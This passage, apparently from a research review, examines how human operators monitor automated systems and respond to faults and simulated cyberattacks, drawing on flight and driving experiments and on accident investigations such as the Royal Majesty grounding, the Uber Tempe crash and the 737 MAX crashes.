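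In the 1993 flight simulation, operators detected the machine's misses more than twice as often when its reliability varied as when it stayed constant. An organisation would not deliberately make a real safety system worse to achieve this, but it can plant harmless test failures instead. Airports already do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see.

The second capsule experiment in effect tested planted failures, by giving half of the participants one wrong diagnosis at the very start. When the aid was wrong again at the end, 2 of those 44 people accepted its diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, people who had seen an early failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, and the others checked 92%. The stated trust of those who had seen the early failure gradually recovered as the aid kept being right, but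 they went on checking. The numbers are small, and people may learn more from a failure they have to deal with themselves than from one they hear about.

Handing the task back to the operator for a while can also help, as Bainbridge suggested. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation like the 1993 one. Everyone monitored the automation poorly for the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the automated task by hand for 10 minutes. After the automation took over again, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who had never done the task by hand. This remedy is better suited to equipment that a person can run by hand, such as a pump, than to machines too fast for manual control.

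Many partially automated cars monitor the driver's eyes or hands and issue a reminder when attention wanders. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested such reminders on a track with 76 drivers, in a car that had steered itself very reliably for about half an hour. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 still hit an obstacle in their lane, a stationary car or a large bag, while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Monitoring where drivers look therefore cannot establish whether they are ready to act.

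### Failures that come once in years

In all of these experiments, the failures happened within a few hours. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour, while the operator of a well-built plant might go ten years without seeing its controller fail.

Manzey and colleagues varied how many correct diagnoses a diagnostic aid gave before it failed. Six of 44 people accepted the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 5 of 44 did so after 20. Complacency may set in early and then level off, as the vigilance decrement does, or 20 cases may be far too few to show a decline in monitoring that continues over thousands. These two possibilities imply very different detection times for a real plant, and no laboratory session is long enough to show which is correct.

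Surprise is also hard to study. People behave differently after a first failure, as the planted failures showed, so each participant provides only one useful observation. With 9 mistakes among 44 people, the true error rate could plausibly be between 11% and 34%.

Some differences between real work and the laboratory make failures easier to handle at work, and others make them harder. A jammed valve usually stays jammed, which gives the operator many chances to notice it, and colleagues or a second alarm may catch what one person misses. Participants in an experiment, however, can guess that something is going to happen, since few experiments involve watching a machine work perfectly. Skills also fade over months and years, and Manzey and colleagues think their experiments may understate how hard it is to return to manual control.

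The same gap limits the evidence on remedies. In the capsule experiments, no one had to stay alert for more than about two hours after an early failure. A plant manager who wants operators to keep checking for a decade would need to know how often to deliberately introduce a failure, and these experiments give no basis for choosing between once a week and once a year.

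## Experiments in which the system is attacked

Those experiments imitated ordinary failures. Six others, with just under 200 participants in total, imitated attacks on pilots and drivers. Five of the six used a simulator. An attacker can choose false information that looks normal or that triggers a response operators have learned to give without thinking.

### False alarms that pilots have to obey

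Smith and colleagues had 30 airline pilots each make four half-hour flights alone, one for practice and one for each of three attacks. The pilots did not know which systems the researchers would attack or when. Two of the attacks produced false alarms.

In one experiment, the collision-avoidance system reported aircraft that did not exist, up to ten per flight. This system first points out nearby traffic and then, if the other aircraft keeps coming, orders the pilot to climb or descend. All but one of the 30 pilots obeyed the orders for as long as the system gave them. After an average of 4.5 orders, 26 pilots changed the setting so that the system could no longer give orders, and 11 of these ended the flight with the system switched off. Three others thought the alarms were false but considered it too risky to turn off the orders, so they kept following them. Two pilots returned to their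 departure airport.

Most of the pilots worked out that the traffic was false. Some said they get such an order at most once a year, and others noticed that air traffic control could not see the other aircraft. Knowing the traffic was false helped little while the system was on, because the rules still required them to obey it.

Switching the system off is defensible but risky. A pilot who normally gets one order a year, and has just had five false ones in half an hour, can be almost certain that the sixth will be false too. Each order also sends the aircraft into a steep climb or descent, which may bring it close to real traffic. But the earlier orders have already moved the aircraft off its planned path, so a real conflict is more likely than usual when the pilot switches off the protection against it.

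In the other attack, a false "pull up" alarm sounded when pilots were about 500 feet above the ground and close to landing. Twenty of the 30 pilots broke off the approach, most of them before descending another 100 feet. The other ten landed, seven of them because they had decided the alarm was false. On the second approach, 11 of the 20 who had broken off switched the alarm system off, and eight landed while it was sounding. The last pilot broke off again and then switched it off. None of the 12 who switched it off said they would trust it later in the flight.

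These pilots took little extra risk, since the ground was fairly flat and most were sure of their position, but the same decision could be fatal in cloud over mountains. An attacker who can set off an alarm can get a crew to disable a safety system that the attacker could not disable directly. In the harm formula, this raises the harm from ordinary errors for the rest of the flight, even if the attack has ended.

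The direct cost of such attacks would mostly come from fuel and delay. Smith and colleagues cite a UK estimate of £10,000 to £80,000 for each diverted flight. A real crew might have coped better, because a second pilot would have shared the work. Twenty-six of the 30 participants said that the simulation limited them at least somewhat, and the lack of a second pilot was one of the main reasons.

### False guidance without an alarm

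The third attack in the same study set off no alarm. The landing system guided pilots down a path that looked normal but ended about two kilometres too far along the runway, so the aircraft was roughly 350 feet too high throughout the approach. All 30 pilots noticed before landing. Four corrected their height by eye and landed, and the other 26 broke off their first approach, at 930 feet on average.

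The cloud ended at about 1,000 feet. Many pilots said everything had seemed fine until they could see the coloured lights beside the runway, which made the problem obvious. The detection time therefore probably depended more on the height of the cloud than on the pilots' vigilance. An aircraft on this path descends about 700 feet a minute, so a pilot at 930 feet has about 80 seconds until touchdown. If the cloud had reached down to 300 feet, the lights would have appeared only about 25 seconds before touchdown. Some pilots added that a false path ending short of the runway would be much more dangerous, because the approach might look normal until very late.

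Pilots did worse when the false signal imitated something that happens on every flight. Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, told 22 pilots that the experiment was a test of cockpit design, and analysed the flights of 21. The pilots flew by hand towards a radio beacon and had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before reaching it. For the ten pilots in the attack group, the needle that pointed to the beacon swung round to point the opposite way when they were still eight miles away. The needle normally does this just after the aircraft passes over the beacon, so a pilot who believed it would think the turn was overdue.

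Without a warning, only four of the ten pilots turned in the right place. All 11 pilots in the comparison group, who had a working needle, turned correctly. Experience can't explain the difference, because the attack group averaged about 6,000 flying hours and the comparison group about 950.

The experiment shows that a false signal can mislead qualified pilots, but the 60% rate is largely a product of the design and is not an estimate of how often attacks fool pilots in general. The researchers set the difficulty so that about half of the participants would fail, because they would learn little from a test that everyone passed or everyone failed. They also switched off the autopilot to keep the pilots busy.

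In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, the attacked pilots were busy with the navigation display. They spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic instruments for speed, height and attitude, while the comparison group spent 60%. This result may apply more widely, because an attacker could use one puzzling signal to draw attention away from a second, more dangerous one.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) measured how long pilots take to respond to an attack. Thirty student pilots, given no warning, flew a simulated light aircraft on three short flights. On the first flight, false distances and headings drew them towards the wrong airport, and on the second, towards the wrong one of two parallel runways. On the third, the airspeed reading fell to zero a few minutes after take-off.

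The students took 47 seconds on average to respond. Beginners took 52 seconds, those with a private licence 47, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor's rating 42. The trend is plausible, but the reported significance test uses a threshold that does not fit a comparison of three groups totalling 30 pilots, so the ten-second gap between the least and most qualified groups is best treated as approximate.

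A real attack could take longer to notice than these simulated ones, because the simulator could not falsify the moving map, which kept showing the aircraft's true position. But the researchers also left out all automatic alarms and the air traffic controllers, either of which might have alerted the pilot sooner.

### Treating an attack as a fault

All 30 students seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. Gontar and colleagues report that their pilots also did not consider an attack when they tried to solve the problem. The airline pilots had mostly suspected faults too. A fault is a sensible first guess, and guessing it does harm only if the remedy for a fault leaves the pilot exposed to the attacker.

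The false landing path shows how that could happen. After breaking off the approach, eight of the 26 pilots kept using the landing system's left-right guidance because they had concluded that only the vertical guidance was faulty. They were right, and this is a good way to deal with a broken component, but an attacker who has falsified one signal may well have falsified the other. Another nine switched to satellite navigation, which attackers can also falsify. Only six landed without any electronic guidance.

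The false airspeed was dangerous for a different reason. A pilot who believes the aircraft has almost stopped moving may push the nose down to regain speed it never lost, and Durieux and colleagues list such steep dives among the dangerous outcomes. Mistaking the attack for a broken instrument would be fairly safe here, because a pilot who distrusts the reading and checks it against the engine and the backup instruments will fly safely in either case.

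More experienced students were quicker to radio for help when they were unsure. They seemed no better than beginners at abandoning their first explanation, although this rests on one analyst's judgement of their behaviour.

### Drivers who notice and carry on

The pilots in these studies were flying the aircraft themselves and had at least some training. *Evaluating Factors That Impact Situation Awareness and Takeover Responses During Cyberattacks* (Aliebrahimi, 2022) tested ordinary drivers who were only supervising. Twenty people each took four drives of about four minutes in a simulated Level 2 car. (Ban and Jeon, who cite the later journal article, call the car Level 3.) The participants believed the study was about driving performance, and they knew they had to watch the road and take over if necessary. An attack began in the last minute or so of each drive.

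| What went wrong | Noticed, out of 20 | Stopped the car, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A flashing light blocked the driver's view and blinded the car's sensors | 19 | 13 |
| The car did not recognise a defaced stop sign | 15 | 10 |
| The instrument panel kept going dark | 19 | 0 |
| The traffic lights at a junction changed every two seconds | 19 | 14 |

Drivers noticed the problem in 72 of the 80 drives but stopped in only 37. In nine others they braked or changed lanes without stopping, and in 34 they did nothing, which led to nine crashes. In the most worrying case, seven people noticed the flashing light and let the car drive on, although they could not see the road and a pedestrian was standing in it.

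Both totals need some adjustment. Aliebrahimi measured noticing with a multiple-choice question after each drive, so a driver who had seen nothing could still guess the right answer or recognise it in the list. The true number who noticed is therefore probably below 72. Three drivers in the stop-sign drive answered the question wrongly but stopped the car anyway, apparently because they saw that it was not going to stop, though they had not noticed why.

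Aliebrahimi also treats stopping as the safest response to all four attacks. That is debatable for the attack on the instrument panel, because the car kept driving normally and a sudden stop can be dangerous. Without that attack, drivers stopped in 37 of 60 drives (62%), but in the other 23 they did not stop a car that was about to run a stop sign, enter a junction with faulty lights or drive blind.

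The result is a problem for the detection model, in which harm ends when somebody notices. Most of these drivers noticed within a minute, but the harm continued because they expected the car to cope or did not know what to do. The result resembles that of the track test, in which drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

### What warnings and instructions change

Lanigan (2025), in *Factors Influencing Driver Response Toward an Instrument Cluster Cyberattack*, staged a cyberattack during drives on real roads. Fifty people each drove a medium-sized truck 20 miles around Fort Collins, Colorado, with a researcher in the passenger seat. About halfway, on a quiet road with room to pull over, the speedometer and engine-speed needles fell to zero, every warning light came on and the dashboard began to beep twice a second. The steering, brakes and engine still worked normally. The attack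 ended when the driver stopped or after 60 seconds.

Of the 50 drivers, 17 knew nothing about an attack, 16 had been warned before setting off that one was possible, and 17 had been given the same warning along with instructions to check their surroundings, slow down and pull over. Nineteen of the 50 were professionals, such as truck drivers, bus drivers and firefighters.

| What drivers knew beforehand | Mean reaction time | Ordinary drivers who stopped | Professionals who stopped |
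|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 seconds | 1 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| An attack was possible | 16.1 seconds | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| An attack was possible, and how to respond | 7.5 seconds | 10 of 10 | 7 of 7 |

Ten of the 11 ordinary drivers without a warning kept going for a full minute with a dead speedometer and a red light that meant stop, although Lanigan had expected everyone to stop, whatever they knew. This group covered 828 metres on average during the attack, compared with 224 metres for ordinary drivers with instructions.

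Lanigan measured reaction time as the time until drivers took their foot completely off the accelerator, and counted those who never did so as 60 seconds. A mean of 30 seconds could therefore come from a group in which half the drivers reacted almost at once and half never did. Because Lanigan deliberately made the attack impossible to miss, the times measure how long people took to decide that it called for action, not how quickly they noticed it.

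The effect of the warning alone is uncertain. The 14-second difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, and only three of the ten ordinary drivers who had the warning stopped. In the group that also received instructions, all ten stopped, a difference that chance would rarely produce. *Impact of Cyber Threat Awareness on Driver Response*, an article on the same experiment, concludes that awareness is not enough without a clear procedure.

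The perfect score partly reflects obedience, since the researchers told people to pull over and then counted how many did. The drivers had also heard the instructions shortly before they needed them, so a trucking company that gave the same three instructions once a year could not expect the same result. Lanigan filled the no-warning group first, to prevent word of the attack from spreading, so only the other two groups were randomly assigned.

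Five of the six professionals who had no warning stopped anyway, presumably because they had learned to stop for any serious malfunction. The sample is tiny, but the result fits that of the airline pilots, whose fault training also helped them. This is encouraging for anyone who trains operators, because a good general rule for malfunctions may protect people against many attacks even if they are taught nothing about attackers.

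A false warning can also do harm. In the beacon experiment, each pilot made two test flights, one of them with a warning from air traffic control that the aircraft might be under attack. The controller did not say which system was affected and refused further radio contact. With the warning, seven of the ten attacked pilots turned in the right place, compared with four without it. But in the comparison group, which was not attacked, three of the 11 pilots made the wrong turn after the warning, and none did without it.

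Neither difference is statistically significant, but the success rate was 30 percentage points higher with a true warning and 27 points lower with a false one. If these effects are real and a wrong turn is equally bad in both cases, such warnings help only when at least 48% of them are true. Real attacks are so rare that a system giving vague warnings would be unlikely to reach that share. More specific warnings might do less damage, and the pilots said they would have liked to know which components were affected.

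Training before the event may work better than a warning during it. Ban and Jeon describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2024) in a simulated Level 3 car, in which training led drivers to scan the road more often and brake in time. Warnings alone were often not enough, because some drivers ignored or misunderstood them.

Of the 30 airline pilots in the cockpit study, 28 thought simulator training for attacks would be valuable, although they were talking to the researcher who had just run the experiment. Some also worried that the training could teach pilots to ignore or distrust systems that are nearly always right. The false alarms had already had this effect within a single flight.

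### When attention is elsewhere

Only one of the six experiments deliberately varied how much attention people were paying. Ban and Jeon put 45 young adults in a simulated Level 4 car, which drove itself along a highway at 55 miles per hour. One group of 15 had nothing else to do, a second typed on a laptop, and a third typed while playing a spoken word game. After about two minutes, a message appeared on the car's central screen with a two-second beep, and the participant had to press a pedal. Each person did this six times with different messages, such as a notice that the destination had changed or a stranger's name listed as the owner of the connected phone.

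People with no other task took 3.79 seconds to press the pedal, compared with 4.57 seconds for those who were typing and 4.62 for those who were also playing the word game. A car at that speed travels about 20 metres in the extra time of about 0.8 seconds.

The effect on situation awareness was much larger. Twice during the experiment, the researchers paused the simulation without warning and asked participants about the road, including what was likely to happen next. People with no other task scored 84 out of 100 on average. The typists scored 29, and those with both tasks scored 30.

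An alert announced every attack, so the response times measure how quickly people react to an alarm, not how long an attack would go unnoticed without one. Every participant responded every time, which is unsurprising because they heard a beep and knew that they should press a pedal. The alerts also came between 110 and 120 seconds into every drive, so people could learn when to expect them.

Two details suggest that the participants were mainly reacting to the beep. They were no faster when the message concerned safety than when it concerned their phone. Most people also need more than four seconds to read a message of about 25 words, the length used here, so many participants probably pressed the pedal before they had finished reading. The car drove normally throughout, and pressing the pedal was always the correct response.

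The awareness scores are therefore the better guide to what might happen without an alert, because a driver who does not know what the road looks like has little chance of noticing that the car is misreading it. The scores fell from 84 to about 30, and if the chance of noticing an attack fell in the same proportion, the mean detection time would nearly triple. This is only an illustration, since the experiment does not show that the two are proportional.

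Participants who were typing spent more total time looking at the road than those with nothing else to do, yet knew much less about it. Ban and Jeon suggest that they were trying to compensate for their divided attention. The finding is surprising enough that it needs to be replicated, but it resembles the capsule experiments, in which people opened the right readings without taking them in.

Alerts can also distract drivers. Ban and Jeon cite a study by Payre and colleagues (2023) of conspicuous and silent failures in a simulated Level 3 car. When a ransom demand appeared on the screen, some drivers stared at it for more than 12 seconds, long enough for a car at 55 miles per hour to travel about 300 metres. People would presumably spend less time looking at an alert that tells them where to look or what to do than at one that only alarms them.

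The closest evidence on unannounced attacks comes from a simulator experiment on Level 2 automation by F. Zhang and colleagues (2023), which Ban and Jeon also summarise. Drivers who received clear warnings looked at the road more and braked sooner. Drivers whose car the researchers manipulated without warning tended to keep looking at other tasks, and intervened late or not at all.

People may get better at this with practice. In an experiment by Louw and colleagues (2019), which Ban and Jeon also describe, the automation repeatedly stopped working without asking the driver to take over. The first time, drivers stared at the instruments and were slow to look back at the road. After several failures, they looked at the road sooner. These were faults rather than attacks, and each was much like the last. An attacker would try to avoid repeating a trick drivers had learned to recognise.

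### The missing combination

The six experiments measured quite different things, which is why their times cannot be put on one scale.

| Study | Participants | Did they expect an attack? | What they were doing | What they could notice | What counted as a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 30 airline pilots | Knew the topic, but not the type or time | Flying alone | False alarms, or a landing path that was too high | Breaking off, obeying or switching off |
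| Gontar and colleagues | 21 pilots | Only on the flight with a warning | Flying by hand | A needle that swung too early | Turning in the right place |
| Durieux and colleagues | 30 student pilots | No | Flying a light aircraft | False speeds, distances and headings | A visible reaction |
| Aliebrahimi | 20 drivers | No | Supervising for about three minutes | Obvious changes to the car or road | A correct answer afterwards, and stopping |
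| Lanigan | 50 drivers | 33 did, 17 did not | Driving by hand | Warning lights and beeping | Lifting the foot, and stopping |
| Ban and Jeon | 45 drivers | Yes | Typing or sitting idle for two minutes | A message and a beep | Pressing a pedal |

Comparing the student pilots' 47 seconds with the 4 seconds of the drivers in the Level 4 car gives almost no evidence about whether pilots are slower than drivers. The students had to work out for themselves that something was wrong, while the drivers only had to respond to a signal.

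None of the six experiments combined a long period of inattention with an unannounced attack. A real attack could come in the seventh quiet hour of an operator's shift, or after a passenger has been reading for half an hour. Ban and Jeon suggest that future research use tasks of 15 to 30 minutes or more, and attacks that change how the car drives. Both changes would probably lengthen detection times, though an attack that makes a car swerve might alert even a very distracted passenger.

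There is also no direct comparison between an attack and a fault with the same symptoms. The landing-path experiment could have included one by giving half the pilots a path that was wrong because of a broken transmitter. Pilots would probably have noticed both equally quickly, since they would look identical from the cockpit. The two cases would differ afterwards, because an attacker could respond to the pilot's remedy.

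A proper test of long inattention would need more people than any of these studies had. If 90% of attentive supervisors noticed a subtle attack in time, but only 70% of those who had been doing something else for half an hour did, an experiment would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each person could be tested only once, because a second attack would no longer be a surprise. Lanigan's truck study, the largest of the six, divided 50 people among three groups.

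## What accident investigations show

Occasionally, a crew has worked alone with a reliable machine for a whole day before being misled in an accident. No experiment has reproduced these conditions, but investigators can often reconstruct such accidents minute by minute from recorders and interviews. Six of the seven accidents below began with a broken part or an honest mistake, so those six are evidence about faults rather than attacks, although some of the faults were as hard to detect as a forged reading.

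### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, and the damage and lost business came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable that came loose from the GPS receiver's antenna.

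The receiver first lost its signal at 12:52, less than an hour after departure, and lost it for good at about 13:12. It then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one, the compass heading and the ship's speed. This method did not account for the wind and current, which pushed the ship west by about half a mile an hour on average. The autopilot kept steering along the planned route as if the estimates were real positions.

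The receiver chirped for one second when it switched. After that, the only sign of the switch was the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display about three inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected the louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark.

As a check, the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. The officers had come to rely on this alarm to detect receiver errors. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they always agreed.

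The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver. They must have read its display about thirty times while it showed the warning letters. All of them knew what the letters meant and testified that they had not seen them. If they had had a one-in-ten chance of noticing the letters at each reading, the chance of missing them thirty times in a row would have been about 4%. But the readings were not independent, because someone who has learned to look only at the coordinates will keep doing so.

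More clues came on the last evening.

| Time | What happened | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | The radar showed a buoy where the chief officer expected the one at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes | It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles away. Glare from the sun hid it, and the officer did not confirm which one it was |
| From 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights | The red lights were on Nantucket, too far from the lanes to be visible there normally |
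| 21:45 and 22:00 | The captain asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | The officer said yes, but had not seen it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The ship was heading for a shoal |
| 22:20 | The ship suddenly veered | The second officer took over the steering, five minutes before the grounding |

The NTSB says that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, though the times it lists give about 33 and a half. Throughout that period the ship had a second, independent receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified to comparing the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding their positions about a mile apart. By then the real gap was probably well over ten miles, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the receivers. A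 depth alarm might also have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

With the same equipment and nobody on the bridge, the ship would almost certainly still have run aground, since the officers changed nothing until the last five minutes. A better autopilot might have prevented the grounding by comparing the two receivers. Officers navigating by hand would have needed Loran-C, depths and lights to find their position, and would probably have noticed the drift as they neared the coast. But traditional bridges also had many accidents, and the Norwegian classification society DNV began working on bridge design because human error was causing so many groundings and collisions.

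The captain phoned or visited the bridge several times a watch, but checked a chart and a radar map that both depended on the faulty receiver. More supervision of this kind would not have helped. Reading Loran-C, which did not depend on that receiver, once a watch would have been far more useful than checking the map ten more times.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

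| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looked down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software predicted a collision and held off braking for one second | Still looking down |
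| 1 | Still holding off | Looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the software planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The software disengaged | Began to steer, at 39 mph |

The car detected something in the road in plenty of time but did not correctly identify it or predict its path. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

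Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They relied on the operator to step in during an emergency, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. The operator was relying on the car and had spent 34% of the time in motion looking down. A television show was streaming on the operator's phone for the whole trip.

The NTSB calls this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show goes well beyond the lapses that researchers measure in laboratories, but one person's misconduct probably doesn't fully explain it. In less than a year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though it rarely reviewed the videos. This operator had already completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

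The crash would have been practically the same with nobody in the seat, but it probably would not have happened if an attentive person had been driving. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. Even a distracted driver might have avoided the crash, because the Volvo's own emergency braking would have been on. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, and the emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory's track test with a dummy gave broadly similar results.

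Better software would also have helped. When Uber simulated the crash with software from six months later, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before impact.

Uber had put two people in each car until about five months before the crash. The second person's main task was to make notes on a laptop, but their presence might well have discouraged the operator from watching television. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds. The operator had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, seven times for at least three seconds, so this system would probably have sent an alert well before the woman stepped into the road.

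### The 737 MAX crashes

The software behind both Boeing 737 MAX crashes was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On 28 October 2018, engineers fitted a Lion Air aircraft with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On its next flight, the stall warning began shaking the control column at take-off, and MCAS later pushed the nose down several times. The captain compared the instruments, concluded that the left-hand ones were wrong and switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail. The crew flew on to Jakarta. A third pilot was riding in the cockpit, which may have helped.

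*Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigator KNKT, explains that the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and that nobody fixed the problem. The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The same warning began at once, and MCAS started pushing the nose down after the pilots retracted the flaps. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

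The pilots of Lion Air Flight 610 noticed immediately that something was wrong but never identified the cause, and nobody had told them that MCAS existed. According to Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, the final report lists nine contributing factors. One was Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to such a malfunction, which was consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. The pilots faced a shaking control column, conflicting speeds and several other warnings at the same time.

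The second crew had more information, because Boeing had described the problem to airlines after the first crash. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and one of its sensors failed almost at once. The Ethiopian *Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau Preliminary Report* (2019) indicates that the first officer called for the correct switches about half a minute after MCAS first acted. With the motor off, the pilots had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but they couldn't, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast. They evidently turned the motor back on a few minutes later, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

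Investigators still disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) names the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. The NTSB (2022) agreed that MCAS played a part but objected that the bureau had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. It published its own comments because the bureau had left them out of the report. Flightradar24 notes that France's investigation bureau, the BEA, also published separate comments, which is unusual. Both sides accept, however, that the software kept acting on a false reading. A crew might have saved the aircraft by managing its speed better, but the design left very little room for mistakes.

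An autonomous aircraft with the same software and the same single sensor would have crashed sooner, since only the pilots' corrections kept the Lion Air aircraft flying. Without MCAS, both crews would still have had false warnings and unreliable instruments, but they could probably have controlled the aircraft, as the first Lion Air crew did after switching off the motor. Telling pilots about MCAS was clearly worth doing, but the Ethiopian crew's experience suggests it was not enough.

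Boeing's remedy was mostly to add automatic checks and limits to MCAS. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is right, but MCAS can stay inactive when they disagree.

### Qantas Flight 72

The crew of a Qantas Airbus A330 recovered from false sensor data on 7 October 2008, while flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the aircraft's three air-data units began mixing brief false values with correct ones at 12:40. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control.

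To filter out false readings, the flight-control computers ignored a sudden jump for 1.2 seconds and used the last good value, but a second false value just after that could get through. At 12:42 one got through, and the computers reacted to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down. The aircraft dropped 650 feet. The captain pulled back on the stick, which seemed to have no effect at first, and then regained control. A smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. The crew landed at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast, about 50 minutes after the first drop. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

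Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, the crew were at cruising altitude and had time to recover. The false command was also brief, whereas MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer and left it there until someone moved it back.

The captain was already flying manually when the nose dropped. In this aircraft the stick sends commands to computers, which can override them to prevent a stall, so switching off the autopilot does not give the pilot full manual control. An aircraft with a direct link from stick to tail would not have dropped, but it would also have lacked protection against real stalls. A fully autonomous A330 might have levelled out once the false value had passed. The crew probably contributed most afterwards, when they sorted through many false warnings and chose to land early instead of continuing with a fault they could not explain.

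Better monitoring could not have prevented the first drop. The crew knew something was wrong two minutes beforehand but had no reason to expect a drop. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. It said seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, and the air traffic controller in Zurich was late to notice. According to the final report by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, the controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which communicate directly with each other, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

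The Boeing's pilots obeyed their collision-avoidance system's order to descend. The Tupolev's pilots heard their system's order to climb, and one of them pointed out that it contradicted the controller's instruction to descend, but they had already started down and the controller soon repeated the instruction. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people aboard the two planes died. The controller did not know what the collision-avoidance systems had ordered.

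The crew's choice is easier to understand given the rules of the time, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about whether to follow the controller or the collision-avoidance system. International rules now clearly require pilots to follow the system even when a controller says otherwise.

The aircraft would very probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed their collision-avoidance systems. The controller's order would probably have worked too if neither aircraft had carried such a system. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed roughly that far below a Boeing that had stayed level. The accident happened because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the collision-avoidance system.

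Better supervision on the ground could have resolved the conflict before either order was needed. The controller was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, and maintenance work that night had disabled the on-screen collision warning and the main telephone system. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger fairly quickly, about two minutes before the collision, but they had no authority over either aircraft and could not reach Zurich despite phoning repeatedly.

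Some newer Airbus aircraft can follow collision-avoidance orders automatically, which removes the choice that the Tupolev's crew faced. Automation also makes false orders more dangerous, because a spoofed order would move the aircraft without a pilot's consent.

### A pilot as the threat

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525, alone in the cockpit, deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The aircraft was working properly, and the compromise came from an insider authorized to fly it.

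Controllers saw within a few minutes that the aircraft was descending without permission. They called it repeatedly and got no reply. The captain tried to get back into the cockpit but could not get past the security designed to keep attackers out. The descent lasted about ten minutes, so people inside and outside the aircraft noticed the problem early enough to intervene, but they had no way to do so.

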